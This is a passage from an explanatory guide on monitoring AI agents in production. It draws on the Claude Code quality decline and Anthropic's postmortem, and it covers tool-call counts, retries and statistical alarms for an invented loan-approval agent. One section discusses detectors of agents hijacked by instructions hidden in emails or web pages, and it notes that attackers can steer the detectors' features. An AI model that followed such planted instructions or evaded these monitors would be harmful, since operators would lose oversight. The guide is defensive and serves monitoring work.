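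This answers the claim that reasoning vanished in March, but not the estimate that it had already shrunk. Each stored block of reasoning carries a signature, a string of characters that remains when the text is hidden. In 7,146 blocks for which Vanik had both the signature and the text, their lengths were closely correlated (r = 0.971). Estimated from signature length, typical reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, before Anthropic hid any of it. The estimates for later March are less certain because nobody outside Anthropic could check them against the text.

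Cherny attributed the earlier drop to two product changes. On February 9, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each step. In early March, the company lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. The display change did not affect the counts of reads and edits, because the logs record tool calls separately from reasoning.

### What Anthropic found

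On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Started | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 |

The first was deliberate. Some users had waited so long for answers at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. The company judged the trade worthwhile, but later called it the wrong choice.

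The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code should have deleted old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. Claude therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in its final answer. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

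Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. InfoQ (2026) notes that staff were using different builds from the public and that the deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. An unrelated display change also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those engineers used to test public builds. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) reports that a public daily benchmark of Claude Code also showed normal results around the time of Laurenzo's post.

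The postmortem supports Laurenzo's central complaint that Claude Code had got worse and that reduced reasoning was part of the cause. It also undercuts some early replies to users. According to VibeCodeHQ, Cherny said, when asked, that he knew of no internal change that could have caused the decline. The deletion bug was active at the time, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes users who felt that the company had blamed them for the problems.

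The dates fit her figures much less well. Reads per edit had fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first change Anthropic named. The stop hook fired between March 8 and March 25, so the deletion bug of March 26 cannot explain those firings, and the April instruction came after her data ended. That leaves only the lower default effort as a possible cause, but Laurenzo wrote that no combination of effort settings had fixed the behaviour her hook was catching, and *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that her team had already been using maximum effort.

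Adaptive thinking, which the postmortem does not list as a cause, fits the February dates better. After reading another user's transcripts, Cherny wrote that the sessions had run at high effort but the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. One user found this helped enormously, while another kept getting poor results. The growth in Vanik's workload is the other main possible explanation for what happened in February, and the public evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

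The analysis is also retrospective. Its measures were chosen after Vanik and Laurenzo had become unhappy with the tool, so the published ones are more likely to be those that got worse. Tracking unread edits from the start would have provided stronger evidence, possibly by late February.

### Harmless falls in evidence use

An agent may read less because it already has what it needs. Once Claude Code has opened a file, the text stays in its context, the material the model can see while it works. Reading the file again is useful only if it has changed or the model has lost track of it. In *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a programmer describes using a hook to make Claude reread its instructions even when they were already in context. This used extra time and tokens, but the programmer hoped it would reduce mistakes. Removing the hook would lower the number of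 reads without taking any information away. Vanik's measure of unread edits has a related weakness. It covers only recent tool calls, so it may count a file as unread if Claude opened it much earlier in a long session.

Caching, which means storing a result for reuse, has a similar effect. Suppose 60 of the lender's 400 daily applications come from people who applied earlier in the month, and the agent has valid income records for 57 of them. If it starts to reuse those records, successful lookups fall from 380 to 323 a day, or from 95% to 81% of applications, even though 380 decisions still have a verified income. The lender should count decisions backed by a valid record, wherever the agent got it, and set a maximum age for records so that the count also falls if the cache stops updating.

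A model with a longer memory might read the lending rules once for every 20 applications, while the previous model read them for each one. Daily reads would fall from 400 to 20. To check that the new model still applies the rules at the end of a batch, the lender can change a limit in a test copy of the rules and see whether the twentieth decision follows the new limit.

Some checks become unnecessary partway through a case. If the lender moves its age check to the start, the agent can refuse a 16-year-old without looking up their income. The overall rate of income checks then falls, but the rate among approved applicants does not.

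Better search results can also reduce the number of citations. Suppose the agent used to cite five overlapping pages for each claim about the lending rules, of which only three supported it. A new search tool finds the one current page, and the agent cites only that page. Citations per claim fall from five to one, while precision rises from 60% to 100% and recall stays the same. If recall had fallen too, some claims would have lost their only support.

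## Tool calls per task

The number of tool calls per task measures how much work an agent does to reach a decision. An operator can compute it from the traces the same day, without labels or reviewers. The count is easy to misread because it can rise with a fault, a harder case or a more careful agent, and some faults make it fall.

### Counting rules

The operator first has to define a task. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) divides a coding agent's work into sessions, requests and steps. A session is a whole conversation, a request is one job the user sets, and a step is one model reply and any tool calls it makes. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) calls a request a turn and counts each model reply and each tool call as a separate step, so the same work can have about twice as many steps as under *TraceLab*'s definition. Tool calls per request are easier to compare,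 and for the loan agent a request is one application.

Each retry should count as a separate call, because the extra calls are what the count is meant to detect. Failed calls should also be counted, with their outcome recorded. In the data from Liu and colleagues, tools that read or search files almost always succeed, but tools that run commands, build programs or edit files succeed only about 73% of the time. Some attempted calls never reach the log. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models Kraishan tested, sometimes wrote a tool call into its message as ordinary text, so no program ran it.

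An agent can also request several calls in one batch. Liu and colleagues found that 7% of batches contained more than one call, and the largest contained 108. If an upgrade makes the loan agent request the credit report and the income record together, the number of batches falls but the number of calls does not.

Sub-agents cause a similar problem. The main agent starts them to do part of the job, and the call that starts one appears in the log as a single entry. If the loan agent hands its credit and income checks to a sub-agent, the main agent's count falls from six to five because one call replaces two, even though the lender's tools still receive both requests. The lender should add the sub-agent's calls to the total for the application.

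Calls also differ in how much work they do. In the TraceLab data, 21.7% of the calls by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, went to a tool that often just waits for an earlier command to finish. A slow server could raise that share without the agent doing any more work. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* that an agent with a command line can update dozens of records in a single call by running a script, while an agent that has to send a separate request for each record would need dozens of calls.

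### Published distributions

Two studies from 2026 show how widely the number of tool calls varies in real use. Liu and colleagues analysed a sample of 13.5 million US sessions with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, from one week in June. Zhu and colleagues released the logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers, including themselves, used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work.

| Tool calls | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
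|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, per request | 4 | 21 | 7.6 |
| Claude Code and Codex, per request | 2 | 30 | 10.8 |
| Copilot, per session | 13 | 111 | 43.6 |
| Claude Code and Codex, per session | 25 | 176 | 101.4 |

The 90th percentile is the value that one task in ten exceeds. In every row the mean is well above the median, because a few very long tasks pull it up. At least a quarter of the requests to Claude Code and Codex led to no tool calls, and 1% led to more than 113.

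An operator shouldn't use these figures as targets. Coding is open-ended, and the number of calls should vary much less for an agent that runs the same few checks on every application. In tests by Bechard and colleagues, two Claude models with a command line averaged between 8.8 and 14.5 calls on business tasks such as creating records and ordering equipment, depending on the model and the platform.

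### Medians, percentiles and counts per tool

A rise in the mean number of tool calls can look like a general change when only a few cases have gone wrong. Suppose 396 of the loan agent's 400 daily cases take the usual 6 calls, and the other 4 get stuck and take 300 each. The mean rises from 6 to 8.9, about the same as if every case took 50% more calls, while the median stays at 6.

The median has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a fault that affects fewer than half the cases. When the income tool failed, the median rose to nine only because the agent retried in about half of its cases. If the agent had made nine calls only in the 112 cases that ended up unverified, and six in the rest, the median would have stayed at six, but the 90th percentile would have risen to nine.

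Counts per tool are better at locating a fault. They can also reveal changes that cancel out in the total, as in this invented example of a typical application:

| Calls in a typical case | Normal | Income tool fails | Income tool fails and agent skips the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income tool | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Lending rules | 2 | 2 | 0 |
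| Record the decision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 6 |

In the last column, the agent retries the income tool twice and no longer reads the lending rules. The total number of tool calls is the same as on a normal day.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) classifies agents' mistakes with financial work in mind. Its categories include missed calls, where the agent didn't use a tool the task required, and unnecessary calls, where it used a tool it didn't need. If an agent makes one mistake of each kind, its total number of calls stays the same. The paper also grades calls by their likely consequences, from looking something up to sending a message outside the organisation. One extra payment would matter more to the lender than three extra lookups, so the lender should separately count calls that move money or change records.

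### Retries after a fault

The loan agent's jump from six calls to nine is larger than an operator would expect from experiments. Kraishan tested whether agents notice faults and measured how much extra work the faults caused. Six models attempted 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading, over 1,920 trials. Each trial was planned with either no fault or a single fault of one of four kinds, partway through the task. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool. A trial ended after 15 calls if the agent had not finished.

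| Fault | Extra steps | Same tool three or more times in a row | Identical call three or more times in a row | Reached the 15-call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | – | – | 23.2% |
| Timeout | 0.53 | 21.4% | 1.1% | 24.8% |
| Plausible wrong value | 0.56 | 22.2% | 0.8% | 25.9% |
| Tool missing | 1.47 | 12.5% | 1.1% | 29.3% |
| Input field renamed | 1.85 | 17.6% | 1.8% | 31.7% |

Kraishan told the agents to call one tool at a time, so a step is roughly one call. A wrong value added only about half a call, which would be hard to see in a lender's daily figures. If the loan agent made 0.56 extra calls in the 28% of cases without a usable income result, its mean would rise from 6 to about 6.2, and its median would probably not change. A real fault might have a larger effect, because a broken income tool keeps failing until someone repairs it, whereas Kraishan's faults occurred only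 once.

The table also suggests that counting consecutive calls to the same tool would catch far more retries than searching for identical calls. Agents usually changed something in the call before trying again, so a search for identical calls would miss most retries.

The 15-call limit makes the extra work look smaller than it was, because an agent that reached it could not make more calls. Nearly a quarter of the trials without a fault reached the limit. Operators often set such limits to control costs, and the share of tasks that reach the limit is itself a useful measure.

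Extra work is a poor guide to how much harm a fault did. Kraishan checked whether each trial left the simulated system in the same state as a run without a fault. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, because the models' behaviour varies between runs. Runs with a renamed field, which caused the most extra work, matched 59.2% of the time, within the normal variation. Runs with a missing tool matched 39.9% of the time. An agent can often work out a field's new name by retrying, but it can't restore a missing tool that way.

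### Loops

Retries can turn into long loops. Liu and colleagues grouped Copilot requests by the tools they used, their length and other features. In one group, which made up 9.1% of requests, the agent went through long series of failures and retries, and the median request took 36 model calls and 34 batches of tool calls. In the most common group, where the agent mainly read files, the median request took nine model calls and seven batches.

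Liu and colleagues conclude that failures can multiply computing work by up to four. Part of that gap exists because they used length as one of the features to form the groups. Many of these loops are also normal programming. A failed build produces error messages, the agent uses them to correct the code, and the next build may succeed.

A stuck agent's results don't change. A programmer's agent that runs a build five times and gets fewer errors each time is making progress, whereas the loan agent is stuck if it calls the income tool five times and gets five empty results. The lender can therefore count consecutive calls that return the same unhelpful result, as well as total calls per task.

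### Lost memory and poor choice of tools

An agent may also repeat work because it has lost the record of doing it. For instance, the bug that kept deleting Claude Code's earlier reasoning led users to report repetition and odd tool choices. Many coding agents also lose material in normal operation, because they replace the earlier part of a session with a summary (compaction) when the session nears the limit of what the model can read at once. In the Copilot data, a typical compaction removed 73% of the material. If the summary leaves out a file's contents, the agent may have to open the file again.

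Liu and colleagues found compaction in 7.8% of sessions, and those sessions made 38.9% of all tool calls, or about seven and a half times as many calls per session as the others. Long sessions are the ones that reach the context limit, so this does not show that compaction causes extra calls. A better test would compare how often the agent rereads files before and after each compaction in the same session. For the loan agent, the equivalent would be fetching the same credit report twice for one application.

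Choosing the wrong tool can increase the number of calls even more. Bechard and colleagues gave an agent both a web browser and a command line and set it 330 tasks on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests. When the agent had to filter a list of records, it often made 30 to 50 browser calls to click through menus, and it frequently ran out of turns. An agent with only the command line did the same job in a few calls.

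Across all the tasks, the two agents succeeded about equally often, in 72.1% and 73.6% of cases, but the one with the browser cost almost four times as much per task. An operator who tracked only success would hardly have noticed a difference between them. The browser was sometimes the better choice. Acting as another user took two clicks in the browser, and the agent without one failed every task that required it.

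### Early stopping

Faults can also lower the number of calls, because an agent that gives up makes fewer of them. Bechard and colleagues compared call counts in successful and failed ServiceNow tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that had only a command line. The two distributions were broadly similar, but the failed tasks clustered more near zero calls and had a slight bump above 30. Apparently some agents failed before making much progress and others got stuck. Tool errors were about as common in successful tasks as in failed ones, so errors alone did not explain which tasks failed.

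Cases with too few calls and cases with too many can cancel out in an average. Suppose 40 of the loan agent's 400 cases stop after one call and eight others loop until they reach 31. The first group makes 200 fewer calls than usual and the second makes 200 more, so the mean stays at six. The median and the 90th percentile also stay at six, but the 5th percentile falls to one and the 99th rises to 31. The lender could instead count the cases with fewer than four calls, too few to fetch every required document, and the cases with more than 20.

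*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested how well the length of a run identifies failures that produce no error message. The agent, a small Llama model, handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers, and a run counted as a success if the database ended up in the right state. Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped when it could still have completed the task, often passing the customer to a human.

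Naagarajan and Streif used AUROC, another name for AUC. A value of 0.5 means that length doesn't help distinguish failed runs from successful ones, and a higher value means that failed runs tend to be longer.

| AUROC | Both | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |

Transcript length alone distinguished many failed runs from successful ones, but the pattern depended on the kind of work. Airline agents worked longer before they gave up, while failed retail transcripts were slightly shorter than successful ones. An operator who learned from the airline runs to flag long transcripts would have done slightly worse than chance on the retail runs.

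More complicated methods did not always beat the simple count of steps. A detector for repeated cycles of actions scored lower, at 0.670, because an agent can give up without repeating anything. A language model asked to judge whether each run had succeeded labelled 99% of the runs as failures, and its confidence in those verdicts ranked the runs no better than chance. The best detector scored 0.787, but it used the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a model from a provider usually cannot see.

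All these estimates are uncertain because so few runs succeeded. A company also would not deploy an agent that fails nine times in ten, and a stronger agent might fail in different ways.

### Judging a single session

Using these patterns to flag individual runs for review works badly when failures are rare, because even a small error rate among the many successful runs produces more false flags than correct ones. At a setting that flagged 10% of successful runs, 25% of the flags from Naagarajan and Streif's best detector would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. They recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first.

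Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the same problem for attacks that hijack an agent through instructions hidden in an email or web page it reads. They tested several detectors that look for hijacking in traces. The simplest used ten features of an agent's behaviour, including the number of calls, how many different tools it used, how often it called the same tool twice in a row, and the share of calls that seemed to change or send something.

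The researchers trained this detector on part of AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial sessions, and tested it on 1,656 others from the same collection, about half of them hijacked. Its AUROC was 0.830. At the chosen threshold it caught 79.5% of the hijacked sessions (its recall) and wrongly flagged 28.4% of the others (its false-positive rate). Its precision, the share of flags that are right, also depends on the share of sessions that are hijacked, *p*:

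precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

If 2% of sessions are hijacked, then in every 1,000 sessions the detector flags about 16 of the 20 hijacked ones and 278 of the other 980. Only 16 of its 294 flags, or 5.4%, are correct. On the test sessions, half of which were hijacked, about 74% of the same detector's flags were correct at the same threshold.

Most tests of such detectors resemble the second situation. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier evaluations in which attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share. At a 2% attack rate, a detector with the same recall would need a false-positive rate of about 1.6% for half its flags to be right, compared with 28.4% here.

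Precision also depends on how closely the harmless sessions resemble attacks. Another detector in the study combined the ten features with counts of each tool. At a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of its flags were correct if the harmless sessions were all ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all hard to tell from attacks. An operator whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work can therefore expect more false flags.

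The detectors did not work on a different set of sessions either. Abbasi and colleagues trained five of them on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, a set of recorded agent runs with different tasks and mostly different tools. Their AUROCs were between 0.473 and 0.520, no better than chance. The ten-feature detector scored 0.482, but it reached 0.741 when trained on AgentDojo itself. This suggests that the features were somewhat informative in both datasets, but the patterns learned from AgentDrift did not apply to AgentDojo. An operator that buys a detector should test it on traces from its own agents before relying on it.

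A language model that judged whether each action served the user's request did transfer. It needed no training on either set and scored 0.930 on AgentDojo. But at a 2% attack rate, fewer than 10% of its flags on AgentDojo would have been correct. For a version built on a stronger model, 32% would have been correct on AgentDojo, but only 5.4% on AgentDrift.

Attackers can also influence some of the features these detectors use, so the detectors may perform worse against someone trying to avoid detection than they did on recorded attacks.

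These limits apply to judgments about single sessions. A fault that affects hundreds of cases can still shift the day's average or percentiles enough to trigger an alarm.

### Harmless changes

Harder cases need more tool calls. For example, an agent that processes loan applications may have to check several sources of income for each self-employed applicant. Suppose these applications take ten calls each and all others take six. If the self-employed share rises from 10% to 30%, the mean rises from 6.4 to 7.2, even though the agent treats both kinds of applicant as before. Separate counts for the two groups would stay at ten and six.

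The mix of users matters for the same reason. Liu and colleagues sorted Copilot users into five types, whose typical number of tool calls per request ranged from none, for people who only asked questions, to 20, for those who gave the agent long jobs. Weekend sessions averaged about a fifth more tool calls than weekday ones, partly because the users with long jobs were more active then. An operator that compared Saturday with Friday could mistake the increase for a fault.

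New tools and documents can also raise the number of calls. When Bechard and colleagues gave agents access to official manuals, the agents used some of their calls to find and read them. Across all three platforms, the manuals made little difference to success. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 73.6% to 67.3% on ServiceNow but rose from 67.6% to 72.3% on ERPNext, a less common business platform, though chance may explain some of these differences. The extra calls were therefore mostly harmless, apart from their cost, but the ServiceNow result is a reason to check success rates after adding a tool.

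A model may also make more calls because it checks its work more. For example, an upgraded loan agent might reread each decision after recording it, to confirm that the system had saved the right loan amount. That would add one call to nearly every case, so the median and the upper percentiles would all rise by one, and the extra calls would go to a tool that was working normally. In the income fault, the extra calls also went to one tool, but many of them returned nothing.

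Asking a model to check more doesn't guarantee that it will. Kraishan added an instruction to two models' prompts, telling them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The models detected no more faults than before and repeated calls about as often.

Tool calls per task sometimes fall because the agent has improved. Bechard and colleagues let an agent save notes on procedures that had worked, such as which field names a platform accepts. The agent spent one or two calls looking at its notes and avoided repeating much of its earlier trial and error. On ServiceNow, its cost per task fell by 44% and its success rate rose by 3.4 percentage points. If the loan agent similarly learned which format the income tool accepts, it would need fewer retries, and the share of cases with a usable income result would stay the same or rise. That share would fall if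 the agent were making fewer calls because it was giving up early.

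## Setting baselines and alarms

If the loan agent approves 70% of its cases one day, the lender has to decide whether that rate reflects a fault or ordinary variation. That depends on how much the rate usually changes from day to day, which the lender can learn only from a period when the agent worked properly.

### The baseline period

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of baseline data. Four weeks would give the lender 11,200 cases, enough to estimate a 62% approval rate to within about one percentage point. With one week, the margin would be about two points.

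A long baseline doesn't help if the system was already broken during that period. If the income tool had been failing throughout those weeks, the lender would record 72% as the normal share of verified cases, and that figure would look abnormal only after someone repaired the tool. Staff should therefore review a random sample of decisions from the period before using it as the baseline, and exclude days with outages, promotions or prompt changes.

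Approval rates can differ between weekdays and weekends. Suppose a lender's agent normally approves 64% of applicants on weekdays and 57% at weekends, averaging 62% over the week. Against that average, an ordinary Sunday looks like a five-point fall, while a fault that raised Sunday's rate by eight points, to 65%, would look fairly normal. The lender avoids both errors by comparing Sundays with earlier weekend days.

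Seasons are harder, because a baseline from September contains no information about December. Last year's records help if the same system was running then, but many agents are newer than that. The lender can also calculate what approval rate to expect from the current mix of applications:

expected rate = sum over segments of (current share of cases × baseline approval rate)

In the earlier example, the agent approved 64% of car loans and 56% of mortgages, and mortgages made up a quarter of applications. If mortgages rise to 40% of applications in spring, the expected rate falls from 62% to 60.8% with no change in the agent. This adjustment corrects only for differences between the segments. If car buyers in December have more debt than those in September, the expected rate will still be too high.

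### Rolling baselines

AWS also recommends replacing old baseline data as new data arrives, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It rightly notes that after a legitimate change, a fixed baseline would eventually flag every day as abnormal. But a fault that grows slowly can become part of a rolling baseline and go undetected.

Suppose the loan agent's approval rate creeps up by half a point a week. After 16 weeks it has gone from 62% to 70%, the same rise that the broken income tool caused. If the lender compares each day with the previous four weeks, the day's rate is only about one point above the baseline, so the alarm may never go off. If the lender keeps the original baseline and uses the limits worked out below, it would probably go off within two months.

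*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends a language model the same prompts every few hours and compares the answers with the first set, which serves as the baseline. The system replaces the baseline with the latest answers only when the evidence of a change passes a threshold. A slow shift therefore keeps adding to the difference until the system flags it.

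The replacement is automatic, however, so a harmful change becomes the new baseline as soon as the system has flagged it. A lender should have a person approve each new baseline and keep the old ones. It can still use a rolling baseline to spot sudden jumps, as long as it also compares each week's data with the last approved baseline.

Some services vary too much for a baseline taken at a single moment. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored one version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 model at several hosting companies. Nearly every check detected a change at DeepInfra, while none did at Moonshot's own service. An operator using a service like DeepInfra's would need to collect its baseline over many days to include the usual variation.

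### A control chart for the loan agent

A control chart plots a signal over time against an upper and a lower limit, and a point outside the limits is an alarm. Factories have used such charts since the 1920s. For an approval rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the standard error gives the typical size of a day's random deviation:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points

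The usual limits are three standard errors ("three sigma") on either side of the baseline, which for the lender means about 54.7% and 69.3%. If nothing changes, the daily rate falls outside them by chance about once in 370 days.

When the income tool fails and the underlying approval rate rises to 70%, the daily figure crosses the upper limit on about six days in ten, so the lender would typically get an alarm on the first or second day. A rise to 66% is much harder to catch, because the daily figure crosses the limit on only about one day in twelve. The first alarm would take about 12 days on average, and the agent would approve about 190 extra loans in that time.

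A smaller lender has a bigger problem:

| Cases in each point on the chart | Limits | Points outside after a rise to 66% | Points outside after a rise to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (one day) | 54.7% – 69.3% | 8% | 61% |
| 50 (one day) | 41.4% – 82.6% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 350 (a week at 50 a day) | 54.2% – 69.8% | 6% | 53% |

With 50 cases a day, the standard error is 6.9 points, and a rise to 70% would cause an alarm on about one day in 50. Plotting one point a week instead of one a day would cut the typical wait for an alarm from nearly two months to about two weeks.

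The choice of signal can matter more than the number of cases. Before the fault, 95% of cases had verified income, with a standard error of 1.1 points and a lower limit of about 91.7%. During the fault, the share fell to 72%, so this signal would alert the lender on the first full day, regardless of the approval rate.

The formula for the standard error assumes that each decision is independent. But an advertising campaign may bring in many similar applicants on the same day, which makes daily rates vary more than the formula predicts. If the lender's daily rates in the baseline period had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, limits of 54.7% and 69.3% would produce a false alarm about every 27 days. The lender should calculate this standard deviation from its own records and widen the limits if necessary.

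### CUSUM

A control chart treats each day separately, so five slightly high days in a row count for no more than one. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the small deviations. To look for a rise from 62% to 66%, the lender takes the halfway point, 64%, and each day adds the difference between the day's rate and 64 to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the lender resets it to zero:

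new total = max(0, old total + today's rate − 64)

On a normal day the rate is about two points below 64%, so the total stays near zero. After a rise to 66%, the total grows by about two points a day. The lender sets the alarm at 7.4 points and keeps a second total, calculated in the opposite direction, to catch falls. Together the two totals give a false alarm about once in 370 days, the same as the control chart.

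In this invented week, the approval rate rises to an average of 66% from day 3:

| Day | Approval rate | Difference from 64 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60.0% | −4.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 65.0% | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 67.5% | +3.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 63.5% | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 67.0% | +3.0 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 67.0% | +3.0 | 10.0 (alarm) |

No single day comes near the control chart's upper limit of 69.3%, but the total passes 7.4 on the fifth day of the change. The total is last at zero on day 2, which is a reasonable estimate of when the old behaviour ended.

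Because both methods have the same false-alarm rate, their average delays are directly comparable:

| Approval rate rises to | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 72 days | 18 days |
| 66% | 12 days | 4.4 days |
| 70% | 1.6 days | 1.8 days |

For the rise to 66%, CUSUM reduces the number of extra loans before the alarm from about 190 to 70. It has no advantage for the jump to 70%, where one day's figure is usually enough to trigger the alarm. Many operators would want both methods, with slightly wider limits on each to keep total false alarms down.

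### The population stability index

Credit-risk teams often measure change with the population stability index (PSI), which compares how two sets of cases divide into groups:

PSI = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

When approvals rise from 62% to 70%, there are two groups:

- approved: (0.70 − 0.62) × ln(0.70 / 0.62) ≈ 0.0097
- declined: (0.30 − 0.38) × ln(0.30 / 0.38) ≈ 0.0189

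The total is about 0.029. Analysts conventionally treat 0.1 as a warning and 0.25 as a substantial change, so a lender relying on this index would miss the broken income tool. The approval rate would have to reach about 76.5% to trigger the warning.

One reason is that the index depends roughly on the square of the change, so small shifts produce very small values. It also doesn't depend on the number of cases. A move from 62% to 70% scores 0.029 whether the lender decided 40 cases or 40,000, although with 40 the move could easily be due to chance. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes earlier research criticising the index for this. The value that chance alone can produce falls as the sample grows and usually rises with the number of groups.

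A better threshold is available from a formula that Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, take from earlier work. If nothing has changed, the index for *B* groups, with *n* cases in one period and *m* in the other, approximately follows this distribution:

PSI ~ χ²(*B* − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

Here χ² is the chi-square distribution, a standard reference for differences between counts. The formula gives the value that the index should exceed by chance only 5% of the time:

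| Groups | Cases in each period | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.169 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.003 |

By this standard, the lender's 0.029 is clear evidence of a change. But with ten groups and only 200 cases in each period, the index would exceed the usual threshold of 0.1 about a third of the time even if nothing had changed.

The index is most useful when applied to the full distribution of a model's scores. When it is computed over ten score bands, it can reveal a change that doesn't affect the approval rate, such as an upgrade that moves many applicants from above 700 to around 640 when the cut-off is 620. The fixed warning level also suits quarterly comparisons of very large groups, where almost any difference is statistically significant and the lender wants to know whether it is big enough to matter.

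Even with the proper thresholds, the index needs large samples. When Karasan and Hekimoğlu shifted simulated data by a quarter of a standard deviation, the index detected the shift in 32% of trials with 200 cases in each sample, 57% with 400 and 96% with 1,000. They recommend at least 400 cases in each sample and at least five expected in each group. They tested the index only on simulated data, so their results don't show how well it would work on a real lender's records.

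### Checking every day

Suppose the lender edits the agent's prompt and wants to know whether the edit changed the approval rate. A standard significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the edit did nothing. That holds only if the lender runs the test once, on a number of cases fixed in advance. If staff rerun the test every evening on all the cases since the edit, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% after 10 evenings, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100.

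Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. Many of them use e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. The idea resembles a fair bet, in which a gambler who starts with $1 should not expect to end up with more. To test for a rise from 62% to 66%, the lender starts at 1 and multiplies by 0.66/0.62 for each approval and by 0.34/0.38 for each refusal. If the true rate is still 62%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

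0.62 × (0.66 / 0.62) + 0.38 × (0.34 / 0.38) = 0.66 + 0.34 = 1

A day with 264 approvals out of 400, or 66%, multiplies the total by about 4. A normal day with 248 approvals multiplies it by about 0.25. If the lender sets the alarm at 20 and nothing has changed, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often or how long the lender checks. Three days at 66% bring the total to about 63, so the alarm comes on the third day.

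A test with this guarantee is slow to detect a change that comes late. Ten normal days shrink the product to less than a millionth, and it would then take 13 days at 66% to reach 20. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total cannot fall below zero. The running sum in the previous example is very nearly the rescaled logarithm of this product, with a floor at zero. The floor also means that CUSUM will eventually produce a false alarm. CUSUM is better suited to indefinite monitoring, and a sequential test to a check that starts at a known event such as an upgrade.

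Leshin and colleagues use e-values to accumulate evidence from their repeated comparisons. In controlled tests with hourly checks, their system detected a different model, a newer version, different serving software or a compressed copy at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The system recorded only one change event for each alteration.

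### Many signals at once

A lender that tracks five signals in each of 40 segments makes 200 checks a day. With alarms set at three sigma, each check has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, so the lender should expect about one every two days. Staff who investigate several false alarms in a row may start to ignore later alarms. AWS similarly warns against treating every anomaly as equally urgent.

To get only one false alarm a year from all 200 checks, the lender would have to widen the limits to about 4.35 sigma, which is 51.4% to 72.6% for the overall approval rate. After the jump to 70%, the rate would cross the upper limit on only about 13% of days, and the average wait for an alarm would grow from 1.6 days to nearly eight.

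The lender could instead keep the three-sigma limits but raise an alarm only after two days in a row outside the same limit. If days are independent, the 200 checks would produce a false alarm less than once in three years, and the jump to 70% would take about four days on average to detect. But a fault lasting a single day would never cause an alarm. A lender might reasonably apply the rule to most segments and keep single-day alarms for a few signals, such as the overall share of cases with verified income.

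Related signals often move together. When the income tool fails, the approval rate, the share of verified cases and the number of tool calls can all cross their limits on the same morning, in many segments. Grouping alarms by time would let staff treat them as one problem.

### Tool-call counts

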